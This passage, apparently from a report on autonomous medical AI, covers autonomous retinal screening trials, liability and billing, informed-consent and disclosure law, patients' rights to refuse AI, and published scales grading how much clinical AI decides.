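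The gap is very large, but much of it comes from convenience. The AI group had the test in a building where they already were, while the others had to make another trip. The trial did not test putting a camera in the clinic and having a specialist read the pictures remotely. That might also have closed much of the gap, though patients would have had to wait for the result.

The AI flagged 25 young people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compared this with 22% in the referral group, but the flagged patients had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had only heard that they were due for a check. Measured against a retina specialist's review, the AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flags were false alarms. The system also had no FDA authorization for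 people under 22, so the result is encouraging for this age group but does not establish whether the system is accurate enough for it.

The other trial took place at an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and far more patients than they could see. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 105 clinic days, 51 to AI and 54 to control. Every eligible patient with diabetes had the AI examination on both kinds of day. On AI days, patients with a negative result went home without seeing a specialist, while on control days every patient saw one. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes for each hour a specialist worked on AI days, 40% more than the 1.14 on control days.

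The specialists completed about 1.12 such visits an hour on days with and without the AI, and the rest of the gain came from 331 visits that the AI finished alone. On AI days, the specialists saw patients with more complex problems, but the clinic scheduled about the same number of treatments for diabetic eye disease each day, 0.61 with the AI and 0.70 without. More people got an answer, but the trial did not show that more got treatment. It included three doctors at one clinic and may have been too small to detect an increase.

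### What "autonomous" left to people

In the five-part account of a decision, IDx-DR took over interpreting the images and deciding whether to refer the patient or repeat the test in a year. People did everything else. A clinician ordered the test, an employee took the photographs, and a clinician told the patient the result and arranged any referral. An eye specialist examined the referred patient, confirmed or rejected the finding, and offered treatment, which the patient could refuse. The FDA's label includes an instruction for physicians to review the results, but none to look at the images.

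Whether IDx-DR diagnoses anything is debatable. The FDA required a warning that it provides "a screening diagnosis only". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes it as a way to find people who need a specialist, not as a source of final diagnoses. The maker's *Autonomous vs. Assistive AI* describes autonomous AI in general as "making clinical and treatment decisions", which goes well beyond what this product may do. A negative result comes closest to a full decision, because the patient goes home and no specialist looks at their eyes until the next test. In most clinics, a negative result is therefore an AI decision without case review.

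### Liability and payment

The company agreed in its contracts to accept liability for the AI's diagnostic errors, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". In 2020, Abràmoff and two co-authors argued that a family physician who orders the test usually cannot read a retinal photograph, and so cannot catch the AI's mistake. They reasoned that the company designed the system and can improve it, so it should be responsible for the result when a clinic uses the product as the label directs. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organization, had adopted a similar policy in 2019.

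The promise probably made commercial sense too, because few physicians would buy a test that exposed them to lawsuits over images they could not interpret. But a contract between the company and a clinic does not stop a patient from suing the physician. A physician who tests someone outside the authorized group, or who never passes on a positive result, would probably still be liable.

The clinic also had to be paid. American insurers pay for outpatient care by procedure code, and the older codes for remote retinal imaging were written for images read by a person. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes, created code 92229 for retinal imaging with automated analysis and a report at the point of care. It took effect in January 2021. Medicare at first let its regional contractors set the price, then introduced a national rate in 2022. The rate covers the clinic's costs,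 such as staff, equipment and software, but includes no payment for a physician's interpretation, because no physician reads the images. In their report on the Bangladesh trial, Abramoff and colleagues described such systems as reimbursable by Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers.

### Comparable products by 2026

By 2026, at least three companies had FDA authorization for autonomous systems of this kind, all for diabetic retinopathy. An exact total is hard to give because the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices does not mark which ones are autonomous. After IDx-DR, the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in November 2022. Their makers could use the device category the FDA had created for IDx-DR.

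AEYE-DS has the same basic use as IDx-DR but can work from one photograph of each eye. With a single image, it had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%, according to the clearance results listed by Innolitics. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) later reported three studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the paper's authors work for the product's maker. Digital Diagnostics has tested a cheaper handheld version of its own system at eight primary care practices, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

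Retinal screening suits this sort of AI unusually well. The input is a standard photograph, experts agree on how to grade it, the disease usually progresses slowly, and a positive result leads to an examination instead of a drug or an operation. A program that renews prescriptions has few of these advantages. LaRocco and colleagues reported in 2026 that the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

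## 2018 to 2026: what patients must be told and what they may refuse

Patients who tested negative with IDx-DR went home on a computer's decision. The FDA's authorization did not settle whether anyone had to tell them this, or whether they could insist on a human reader. American consent law developed around surgery and rarely requires clinicians to tell patients what software they use. Since 2018, European data protection law has restricted decisions made by computers alone, and several American states have passed disclosure laws since 2024.

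### The right to decide about one's own body

In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital with a stomach complaint. She agreed to an examination under ether but, by her account, repeatedly told the staff not to operate. Surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene and lost some of her fingers. In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), the Court of Appeals of New York held that every mentally competent adult has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that only the physicians could be responsible.

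In 1959, William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. Canterbury did not object to the operation, but he did not know its risks. Spence had not mentioned the risk of paralysis, which he later put at about 1%. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, lost the use of his legs within hours, and still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that warning patients might put them off surgery they needed.

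In 1972, most courts judged a physician's disclosure by what other physicians customarily told patients. That year, in *Canterbury v. Spence*, the D.C. Circuit held instead that a physician must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding whether to accept the treatment. The court allowed exceptions for emergencies and for patients whom the information would seriously harm. American states remain divided between the two standards.

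The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby was badly injured. Under the court's test, a doctor must also disclose any risk that the doctor knows, or should know, this particular patient would probably care about.

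Under *Montgomery*, a patient has the right to choose among "the available forms of treatment", but a hospital does not have to create a new one. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that deciding which alternatives are reasonable enough to discuss is largely a matter of professional judgement. So if a hospital no longer has people reading a certain kind of scan, it may not have to offer a human reading.

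### Whether AI's part is material

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Harvard law professor Cohen imagined a man with prostate cancer whose physician recommends surgery and carefully explains its risks, but does not mention that AI recommended it after analysing the man's records. Cohen compared the case with several situations that courts had already considered.

AI might be one more input to the physician's thinking, like a journal article or a half-remembered lecture. Nobody expects physicians to list those, so the man would have no claim. AI might instead resemble a substitute surgeon. A New Jersey court found a breach of consent when a patient had agreed to one surgeon and someone else operated. Cohen thought this comparison grew stronger the more automatically a physician adopted the AI's recommendation. On that reasoning, the comparison fits IDx-DR much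 better than it fits a potassium warning.

Cohen also thought opaque AI was more like aspirin than like a Magic 8-Ball, whose use any reasonable patient would want to know about. He reasoned that physicians can properly recommend a drug without knowing how it works if they have good reason to believe it is effective.

Cohen concluded that American law generally does not require physicians to disclose that AI helped them form a recommendation. The argument for disclosure is stronger when the AI is opaque, has an outsized role or serves mainly to cut costs, but he was unsure that courts would accept it even then. A physician who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks is at greater legal risk. Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) reported much the same view from another law professor, Sara Gerke. According to *Ten years on*, a review of the law since *Montgomery*, English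 courts had not yet ruled on whether doctors must disclose the risk that a machine-learning system is wrong.

Hospitals may have their own duty to obtain informed consent. Cohen cites a 2012 Utah case in which a child died after the failure of a ventilator that the hospital had only for a sales demonstration. The Utah Court of Appeals held that a hospital should obtain informed consent when it authorizes unfamiliar equipment under its control. Few courts have followed the decision, but newly installed AI fits the court's description of such equipment fairly well.

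Even where a duty to disclose exists, a patient would struggle to win damages. Under *Canterbury*, the patient must show that the undisclosed risk caused harm and that a prudent person who knew of it would probably have declined the treatment. If Cohen's patient suffers a complication the surgeon did warn about, the patient would have to show that a prudent person would have refused the same operation on learning that software had also recommended it.

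Others have criticized the gap between what the law requires clinicians to disclose and what honesty requires. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that clinicians should disclose AI's involvement out of truthfulness even when the law does not require it, partly because patients may never think to ask. *Race in the Machine* objects to a system in which patients of colour need not be told that software is managing their care, even though that software probably encodes past inequities.

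Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues considered whether the use of AI is material to patients. In Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), they cited surveys suggesting that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it. But they did not want every tool disclosed. Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarizes their concern that disclosing them all would overwhelm patients and erode trust.

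In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello says the decision to tell patients about AI should depend on how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient can do anything useful with the information, such as opt out. For autonomous retinal screening, both considerations favour telling the patient, because a missed case can lead to blindness and the patient could see an eye doctor instead. A hospital patient can do much less with the information that software is monitoring them for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, though the potential harm is greater.

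### Disclosure laws in the United States

Some states have replaced the uncertain common-law duty with a definite one. The table draws mainly on Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of state rules as of May 2026.

| Law | What triggers the duty to disclose | What removes or relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, in effect since January 2025 | A health care provider uses generative AI to communicate with a patient about clinical matters | A licensed provider reads and reviews the communication first |
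| Texas SB 1188, in effect since September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations drawn from the patient's record | Clinician review does not remove it, because the law requires both review and disclosure |
| Texas HB 149, in effect since January 2026 | A provider uses AI in a health service or treatment | In an emergency, the provider may disclose later, as soon as reasonably possible |
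| Utah's AI Policy Act, as amended in 2025 | A patient is about to interact with generative AI that collects health data or gives personalized medical advice | It covers direct interaction, so AI that only the clinician sees falls outside it |

Suppose AI drafts a message telling the woman on lisinopril that her kidney tests are fine, and her physician reads and sends it. Texas law requires someone to tell her about the AI, but California law does not.

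California's exemption makes sense if the physician really checks the draft, since the message is then the physician's own. But it shares the weakness of the Cures Act exemption, because a physician may approve drafts without thinking, and the patient then gets neither the check nor the warning. Texas avoids that problem, though patients may learn very little from its notice if clinics reduce it to one general sentence in their registration forms.

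Mississippi's medical board has gone further since 2019, listing AI among complementary and alternative medicine practices and requiring the patient's informed consent to its use. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, while the EU's AI Act has since August 2026 required it when a patient interacts directly with an AI system.

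### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. European data protection authorities count decisions about access to health services as significant.

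Article 22 has three exceptions. An organization may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person may still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

The limits on health data are stricter. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Hospitals usually process health data on the ground that they need it to provide care, but that ground is not sufficient under Article 22. A French clinic that let AI renew lisinopril without review would therefore probably need the patient's explicit consent, unless a specific law authorized the practice.

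A clinic might try to avoid Article 22 by having a physician approve each renewal. Under the data protection authorities' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so token approval is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case where a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would be stuck between a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that legally had decided nothing.

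If clinicians nearly always follow a medical risk score, the score could meet the same test, and the company that calculates it might be the one making the decision. It is uncertain how far the reasoning extends, because the case concerned credit, and a physician who examines the patient has evidence that a lender lacks. Even so, under this reasoning, whether a decision is AI-informed or autonomous depends on how closely people follow the AI's output in practice. Britain relaxed its own version of Article 22 in 2025 but kept tight limits on decisions that use health data.

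Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions made using high-risk AI systems. If such a decision significantly affects a person and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they may ask the organization that used the system what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only systems on a list in the Act. The list includes systems for determining eligibility for public health services and for emergency triage, so a patient whom AI placed low in an emergency queue could request an explanation. It leaves out most diagnostic software, which becomes high-risk through the medical device rules instead, so a patient whose scan was misread by AI probably could not use the article.

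The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing until December 2027 at the latest the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk. A delay would probably also postpone the right to an explanation in practice, since that right depends on the classification.

### Refusing AI

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They gave three reasons. Physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it, so a patient may reasonably want a person in that role. AI can be biased and opaque, and a patient usually cannot check how well it works for people like them. Patients may also rationally worry about how AI will affect health care as a whole, and may not want to take part.

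The argument from bias would weaken if developers published reliable results for each group of patients. The argument about the future of health care is more unusual, because refusing to have AI read a scan does little to change that future. But the law has never required patients to have good reasons for refusing treatment, so the weaknesses in these arguments may not matter much.

The main practical objection is that accommodating a refusal can require extra resources. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) separates two requests that sound alike. A patient has a strong claim when she asks a clinic not to send her records to an outside AI company, because the clinic only has to refrain from doing something. Her claim is weaker if she asks for a complete alternative service, which takes staff time and equipment. At the overstretched Bangladeshi eye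 clinic described earlier, anyone who refused the AI would have taken a specialist's time from another patient.

Patients who refuse AI may also get worse care. Temsah and colleagues warn that their reviews could be slower and their data used less thoroughly, and that they could be left with second-class care if AI assistance becomes normal. They add that refusal can be a rational response to uncertainty for patients whose populations are missing from the AI's test data. Competent adults may already refuse treatments that would clearly help them, so the risk of worse care justifies warning these patients but not overruling them. Worse care is a stronger objection if clinics punish refusal by providing less than they could.

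The hardest problem with refusing AI is that it often cannot be separated from the rest of a patient's care. One system may search the records, draft the notes, estimate risks and suggest treatments at once. A bioinformatician quoted in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 focus-group study, asked whether surgeons should also need permission for their choice of suture. Temsah and colleagues recommend asking patients which uses they object to, then explaining which ones the clinic can avoid. That seems workable, but it gives patients a much narrower right to refuse than Ploug and Holm wanted.

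Holland & Knight lists few American rights to decline AI, mostly in mental health care. New Mexico lets therapy clients opt out without any loss of quality. Wisconsin requires certain crisis centres to recognize a client's right to decline services delivered through AI. A 2026 Maine law bars therapists from refusing treatment solely because a client does not consent to AI.

These rules still need enforcement. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis SB 903* (2026) mentions a complaint that a therapist had used AI to write notes even though the client had opted out. Opt-outs are also easier to honor in therapy, where the therapist can still write notes by hand, than in a hospital, which cannot readily remove AI from a scanner.

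### What patients say they want

In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt found in a 2023 national survey of 2,039 adults that about two-thirds had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Stanford Health Policy cites another survey in which 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified if AI was used in their care.

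In 2023, Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries. Of these, 57.6% viewed AI in health care favourably, but 72.9% preferred a physician to lead decisions. The two results are compatible because patients can welcome AI as an adviser without wanting it to lead decisions.

Such answers show what people think when asked, but not how many would refuse AI if refusing meant a six-week wait or a second trip. A 2023 experiment by Christopher Robertson and colleagues came closer to a real choice by asking more than 2,400 American adults to choose between a human doctor and an AI clinic for a diagnosis. About 53% chose the doctor. More of them chose the AI if their own physician had explained that it was more accurate.

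Patients' behaviour can differ from their survey answers. In the American trial of diabetic eye screening in young people, everyone in the AI group completed the examination, though people who agree to join an AI trial are probably more willing than most. Most of the surveys also predate the widespread use of chatbots for health advice. They are good evidence that patients want to be told, but weaker evidence of what patients would do once told.

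### Patients who cannot decide

An unconscious patient, or one with advanced dementia, cannot consent. Under American law, clinicians first look for instructions the patient left, and for an agent the patient appointed or a guardian chosen by a court. If there is neither, most states list who decides by default. The typical order is spouse, adult children, parents, then siblings, and some states add close friends. This surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows, what is best for the patient. In England and Wales, relatives have no automatic power to decide. Clinicians consult them and then act in the patient's best interests, unless the patient appointed an attorney or validly refused the treatment in advance.

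In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients stated their wishes about hypothetical treatments and surrogates tried to predict them. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, and neither were those who had discussed the subject with the patient beforehand.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, a rule that always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual. Annette Rid and David Wendler built on this idea in 2014 when they proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from the stated preferences of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained on the patient's earlier medical choices and their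 own writing, such as emails and social media posts.

Critics object that a prediction based on similar people treats the patient as a member of a group, when the aim is to respect an individual. The personal version partly avoids this, but what someone wrote at 40 about work and holidays may reveal little about whether they want a ventilator at 80. This version is also hard to test, because the patients who need it cannot confirm the answer. Many people might prefer a spouse's mistaken decision to a program's correct one, since some patients care as much about who decides as about the result.

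State laws on default surrogates name people, not software, so a predictor could lawfully advise a surrogate but not replace one. The decision would then be AI-informed, and a grieving family might find it very hard to go against the program's answer. The safest version would probably require the patient's agreement while they can still give it, and a record of whether they want the prediction to outweigh their family's view.

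### Patients who act on a chatbot's advice

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Without a clinician's permission, these users can follow its advice to change their diet, buy non-prescription drugs, skip an appointment or stop taking a prescribed blood pressure drug such as lisinopril.

People may not get the full benefit of a chatbot's medical advice. In a randomized trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. The chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out important details, and did no better than people using their usual methods. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

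American physicians described a more dangerous case in 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. He had bought the chemical online, so no pharmacist or physician had a chance to stop him.

The prescription requirement does create such a chance, and self-determination largely ends there. The woman on lisinopril may refuse it for any reason, but however well she understands the risks, she may not obtain it without someone authorized to prescribe or dispense it. Courts have accepted this difference. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit, the court that decided *Canterbury*, held that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to experimental drugs that had passed only early safety tests.

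The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that the asymmetry is a mistake, because patients who may refuse a life-saving drug against medical advice should also be free to take a risky one. Her argument is strongest for drugs that mainly endanger the person taking them. It is weaker for antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, and for lisinopril during pregnancy, because the drug can injure the fetus.

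A rule the FDA issued in December 2024 lets a company seek approval to sell a drug without a prescription if buyers must first meet an added condition, such as passing an online questionnaire. In a trial of 1,196 people published in 2024, Steven Nissen and colleagues tested a web program that applied fixed criteria to decide who could buy a cholesterol drug. Its first answers agreed with clinicians' judgements about 91% of the time. Under such a scheme, the patient chooses the drug and the program decides whether she may buy it, with no prescriber involved.

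## 2020 to 2026: scales that grade how much the AI decides

When the FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018, people usually sorted medical AI into two kinds, assistive and autonomous. Since 2020, researchers and professional bodies have published at least ten scales with finer divisions. Several borrow from the levels used for self-driving cars, and the idea of such levels goes back to a 1978 report on underwater robots.

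### From underwater robots to the stages of a decision

An operator steering a distant undersea vehicle could not always see what was happening and send a command back quickly enough, so a computer on the vehicle had to make some decisions itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways to divide a task between the two:

1. The person does the whole task.
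2. The computer helps by listing options.
3. It lists options and suggests one.
4. It selects an action, which the person may or may not perform.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. It does the whole task and then tells the person.
8. It does the whole task and tells the person only if asked.
9. It does the whole task and decides whether to tell the person.
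10. It also decides whether to do the task at all.

A lisinopril renewal that waits for a physician's approval is at level 5. If a program sends the renewal to the pharmacy and then notifies the physician, the renewal is at level 7. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out, so a program could move from level 7 to level 9 without making any more of the medical decision.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading automation separately at four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They advised caution about automating the choice when errors have serious consequences, because people who only watch a machine tend to trust it too much and lose track of the situation. Their stages resemble the five parts of a clinical decision but don't include authorizing. This omission matters in medicine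 because a physician may sign for a choice that a machine made.

Surgical robots show why it is useful to grade analysis, decision and action separately. According to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, the surgeon plans and controls every movement of most FDA-cleared robots, but a few can drill bone or tie a knot once the surgeon has set the parameters. A bone-drilling robot therefore rates high on action and low on decision, while mammography software rates high on analysis but takes no physical action on the patient.

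Some engineers doubt that levels predict much. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the human performance data needed for the theory's predictions existed, and quoted a 1985 judgement that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will." If they are right, a hospital can use a level to describe a system, but not to predict how well its staff will catch the system's mistakes.

### Levels for clinical software

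Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak published an influential medical scale in 2020. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement from their Harvard programme, describes it as a risk-based model. The scale grades a system by who watches for medical problems and responds to them, whether a clinician is available as a backup, and how narrow a range of diseases, health systems and populations it is meant for.

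Level 1 software presents data, for example by highlighting suspicious areas on a mammogram. Level 2 software supports a decision, perhaps with a risk score that a clinician interprets. At level 3, the AI makes the recommendation, with a clinician always available as a backup. Level 4 AI works without a backup, and level 5 AI would do so in any medical setting. Bitterman and her colleagues thought level 5 was unlikely to be safe in the near term, because developers would have to retest the system for each new population and field of medicine. They would hold the clinician liable for errors made with assistive software. At level 3, liability would depend on whether the AI or the backup clinician caused the error.

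By the 2020 definitions, IDx-DR reaches level 4 at most, because its FDA authorization covers one disease in a limited group of patients. The breadth criterion is easy to overlook, and *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* puts IDx-DR at the most advanced of five levels, full automation.

Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, were developing software that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Their scale runs from 0 (no AI) to 4:

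- At level 1, the AI suggests a dose and clinicians may ignore it.
- At level 2, the AI changes the dose while a clinician checks continually.
- At level 3, nobody watches continuously, but the AI asks for help when it is unsure.
- At level 4, there is no human backup, which Festor and colleagues called unrealistic and perhaps undesirable.

Level 3 requires software to detect when its answer might be wrong, because otherwise it could not request help. Most other scales have no such technical requirement. Level 3 also moves responsibility for the decision from the human to the AI, which is hard to apply in law because nobody can sue or discipline a program. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (Abramoff, Tobey and Char) avoids that problem by defining autonomous AI as AI that decides without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Oddly, under this definition the same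 software would stop being autonomous if the company withdrew its promise to assume liability, even though the patient's experience had not changed.

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney read the FDA documents for 49 machine-learning devices authorized by February 2020 to see how each one divided tasks with the clinician. Their paper, *How machine learning supports clinician decision making*, describes the three levels they found. An assistive device does work that overlaps with the clinician's, as when a radiologist has to accept or dismiss each mark on a mammogram. A device that gives autonomous information supplies something clinicians can rely on, such as a measurement of heart rhythm, and they make the decision. A device that makes an autonomous decision completes the task, and either the clinician or the device acts on the result.

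The researchers classed 23 devices as assistive, 12 as autonomous information and 14 as autonomous decision. The last group included IDx-DR, but most of the others were triage programs that flag scans showing a possible stroke or other emergency so that someone reads them sooner. The classification relied on the manufacturers' instructions, so it reflects what clinicians are supposed to do with a device, which may differ from what they actually do.

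### The billing categories

The AMA's categories probably have the most practical force, because they guide the wording of the procedure codes behind insurance payments. The association introduced the categories in 2021, and its coding panel revised them in May 2026. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* now defines them as follows:

- **Assistive** software provides relevant data without deriving a score or classification and without drawing conclusions. A physician or another qualified professional must interpret the output.
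- **Augmentative** software derives something new, such as a risk score or an index, that contributes to the patient's care. It does not interpret the result.
- **Autonomous level I** software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a professional must accept or reject.
- **Autonomous level II** software recommends treatment and gives a professional "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action."
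- **Autonomous level III** software starts treatment automatically and continues unless a professional intervenes. Physicians review its performance, typically over many interventions.

The old distinction between assistive and augmentative software was hard to apply. AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) says that assistive software "detects" data and augmentative software "analyzes and/or quantifies" it, but its example of assistive software is a program that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from a heart tracing. Under the new wording, such a program would probably be augmentative if it reports a score. A new kind of score must also be shown to affect how clinicians manage patients. For level III, the earlier text specified only that a physician had to take the initiative to contest the AI's action, while the revision requires oversight.

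### Scales for language models and agents

A single language model can explain a term, summarize a chart and draft an order, so *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) grades how the model is used. At L0 the model gives general information, such as what an MRI scan is. At L1 it extracts or combines information, for example by listing the drugs in a discharge note. At L2 it advises on whether a particular patient needs an MRI, and at L3 it gathers the earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for a clinician's signature.

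The scale's main contribution is to match each level to the evidence it needs. At the lower levels, Ye and colleagues want tests of factual accuracy. At L2 they want tests of reasoning and of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and at L3 they want tests of safe tool use. A high score on a medical licensing exam would therefore be weak evidence that a model can safely queue orders. Even the highest level requires human approval, so the scale does not cover a prescription that takes effect immediately.

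Other scales do cover that step. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sets out four levels. At A0 the agent only suggests, at A1 it drafts for sign-off, at A2 it acts only after passing set checks, and at A3 it completes tasks by itself. The survey pairs each level with risk tiers and minimum controls. At A2, for instance, software rules check every action, a person authorizes the risky ones, and staff can reverse an action where feasible.

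Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, use three levels for agents that work with medical images: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. A fully autonomous agent must run the whole process, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and they wrote in July 2026 that no current system fully reached this level. LumineticsCore, as IDx-DR is now called, checks the image and gives a result, but clinic staff arrange the referral.

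Some specialties have their own scales. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* adapts the six levels used for cars. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* states, for each level, who has authority, how people supervise the AI and what clinical limits it must work within.

*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) classifies each of a system's tasks separately instead of grading the whole system. Each task gets one of three kinds of authority: monitoring, augmentation or automation. The paper's example is an agent that watches a heart patient through a wearable patch. The agent collects and processes the signal automatically, helps a clinician judge how urgent an abnormal rhythm is, and calls an ambulance only after a clinician confirms. This describes the agent far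 better than one number would. However, combining the tasks with every disease, setting and profession produces billions of possible categories, and no regulator could test more than a tiny share of them.

### Four systems on ten scales

The table applies the published definitions to four systems. Prescription renewal appears twice because its placement depends on whether a physician must approve the renewal first. Most of the placements are judgements, since few of the scales' creators classified these systems.

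| Scale | Mammogram marker | Sepsis alert | LumineticsCore | AI renewal awaiting approval | AI renewal sent at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 4 for a referral, 7 for a negative result | 5 | 7 |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, latest stage automated | Analysis or decision | Analysis | Decision | Decision | Action |
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 with a clinician on call, otherwise 4 |
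| Festor and colleagues, 0 to 4 | 1 | 1 | About 3 | 1 | 3 if it can ask for help |
| Macquarie University, three levels | Assistive | Assistive or autonomous decision | Autonomous decision | Assistive | Autonomous decision |
| AMA, 2026 wording | Assistive | Assistive or augmentative | Autonomous I | Autonomous I | Autonomous III |
| Ye and colleagues, L0 to L3 | Outside the scale | Outside the scale | Outside the scale | L3 | Above the scale |
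| *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, A0 to A3 | A0 | A0 | A0 | A1 | A2 or A3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | Short of 3 | 2 | Near 3 |
| Safavi-Naini and colleagues, by task | Augmentation | Augmentation | Automation of image reading | Augmentation | Automation |

LumineticsCore's rank varies the most between scales. It is near the top of several because no clinician reads the image, but at the bottom of the agent scale because it takes no action in another computer system. Its two possible results also belong at different levels on the 1978 scale, because only a referral needs someone to act on it.

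The renewal awaiting approval is assistive on the Macquarie researchers' scale and autonomous on the AMA's. The scales differ because the AMA's definitions use "automatically" only for how the software gets from input to output. In effect, the AMA's categories describe who did the interpreting, which matters for payment, and not who has the authority to decide. LumineticsCore and the renewal are therefore both level I, even though a family physician can usually check only the renewal.

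The sepsis alert's category depends on small details of its design. Under the AMA's wording, it is assistive if it shows a general warning and augmentative if it shows a score. The Macquarie scheme could class it as an autonomous decision, as it does similar stroke alerts, but Festor and colleagues put the stroke alerts at level 1. Both placements are defensible, because the stroke alerts reorder the radiologist's queue by themselves, but a physician still diagnoses the stroke and chooses the treatment.

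### What one level leaves out

A level describes a whole system, but many systems behave differently from case to case. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes AI that acts alone on some patients and only advises on others, using set criteria. If such a program clears 60% of scans by itself and passes the rest to a radiologist, that percentage and the rule that selects those scans describe it better than the label "autonomous" or "assistive". *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly recommends reporting four things separately for hospital robots: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets the goals and remains accountable.

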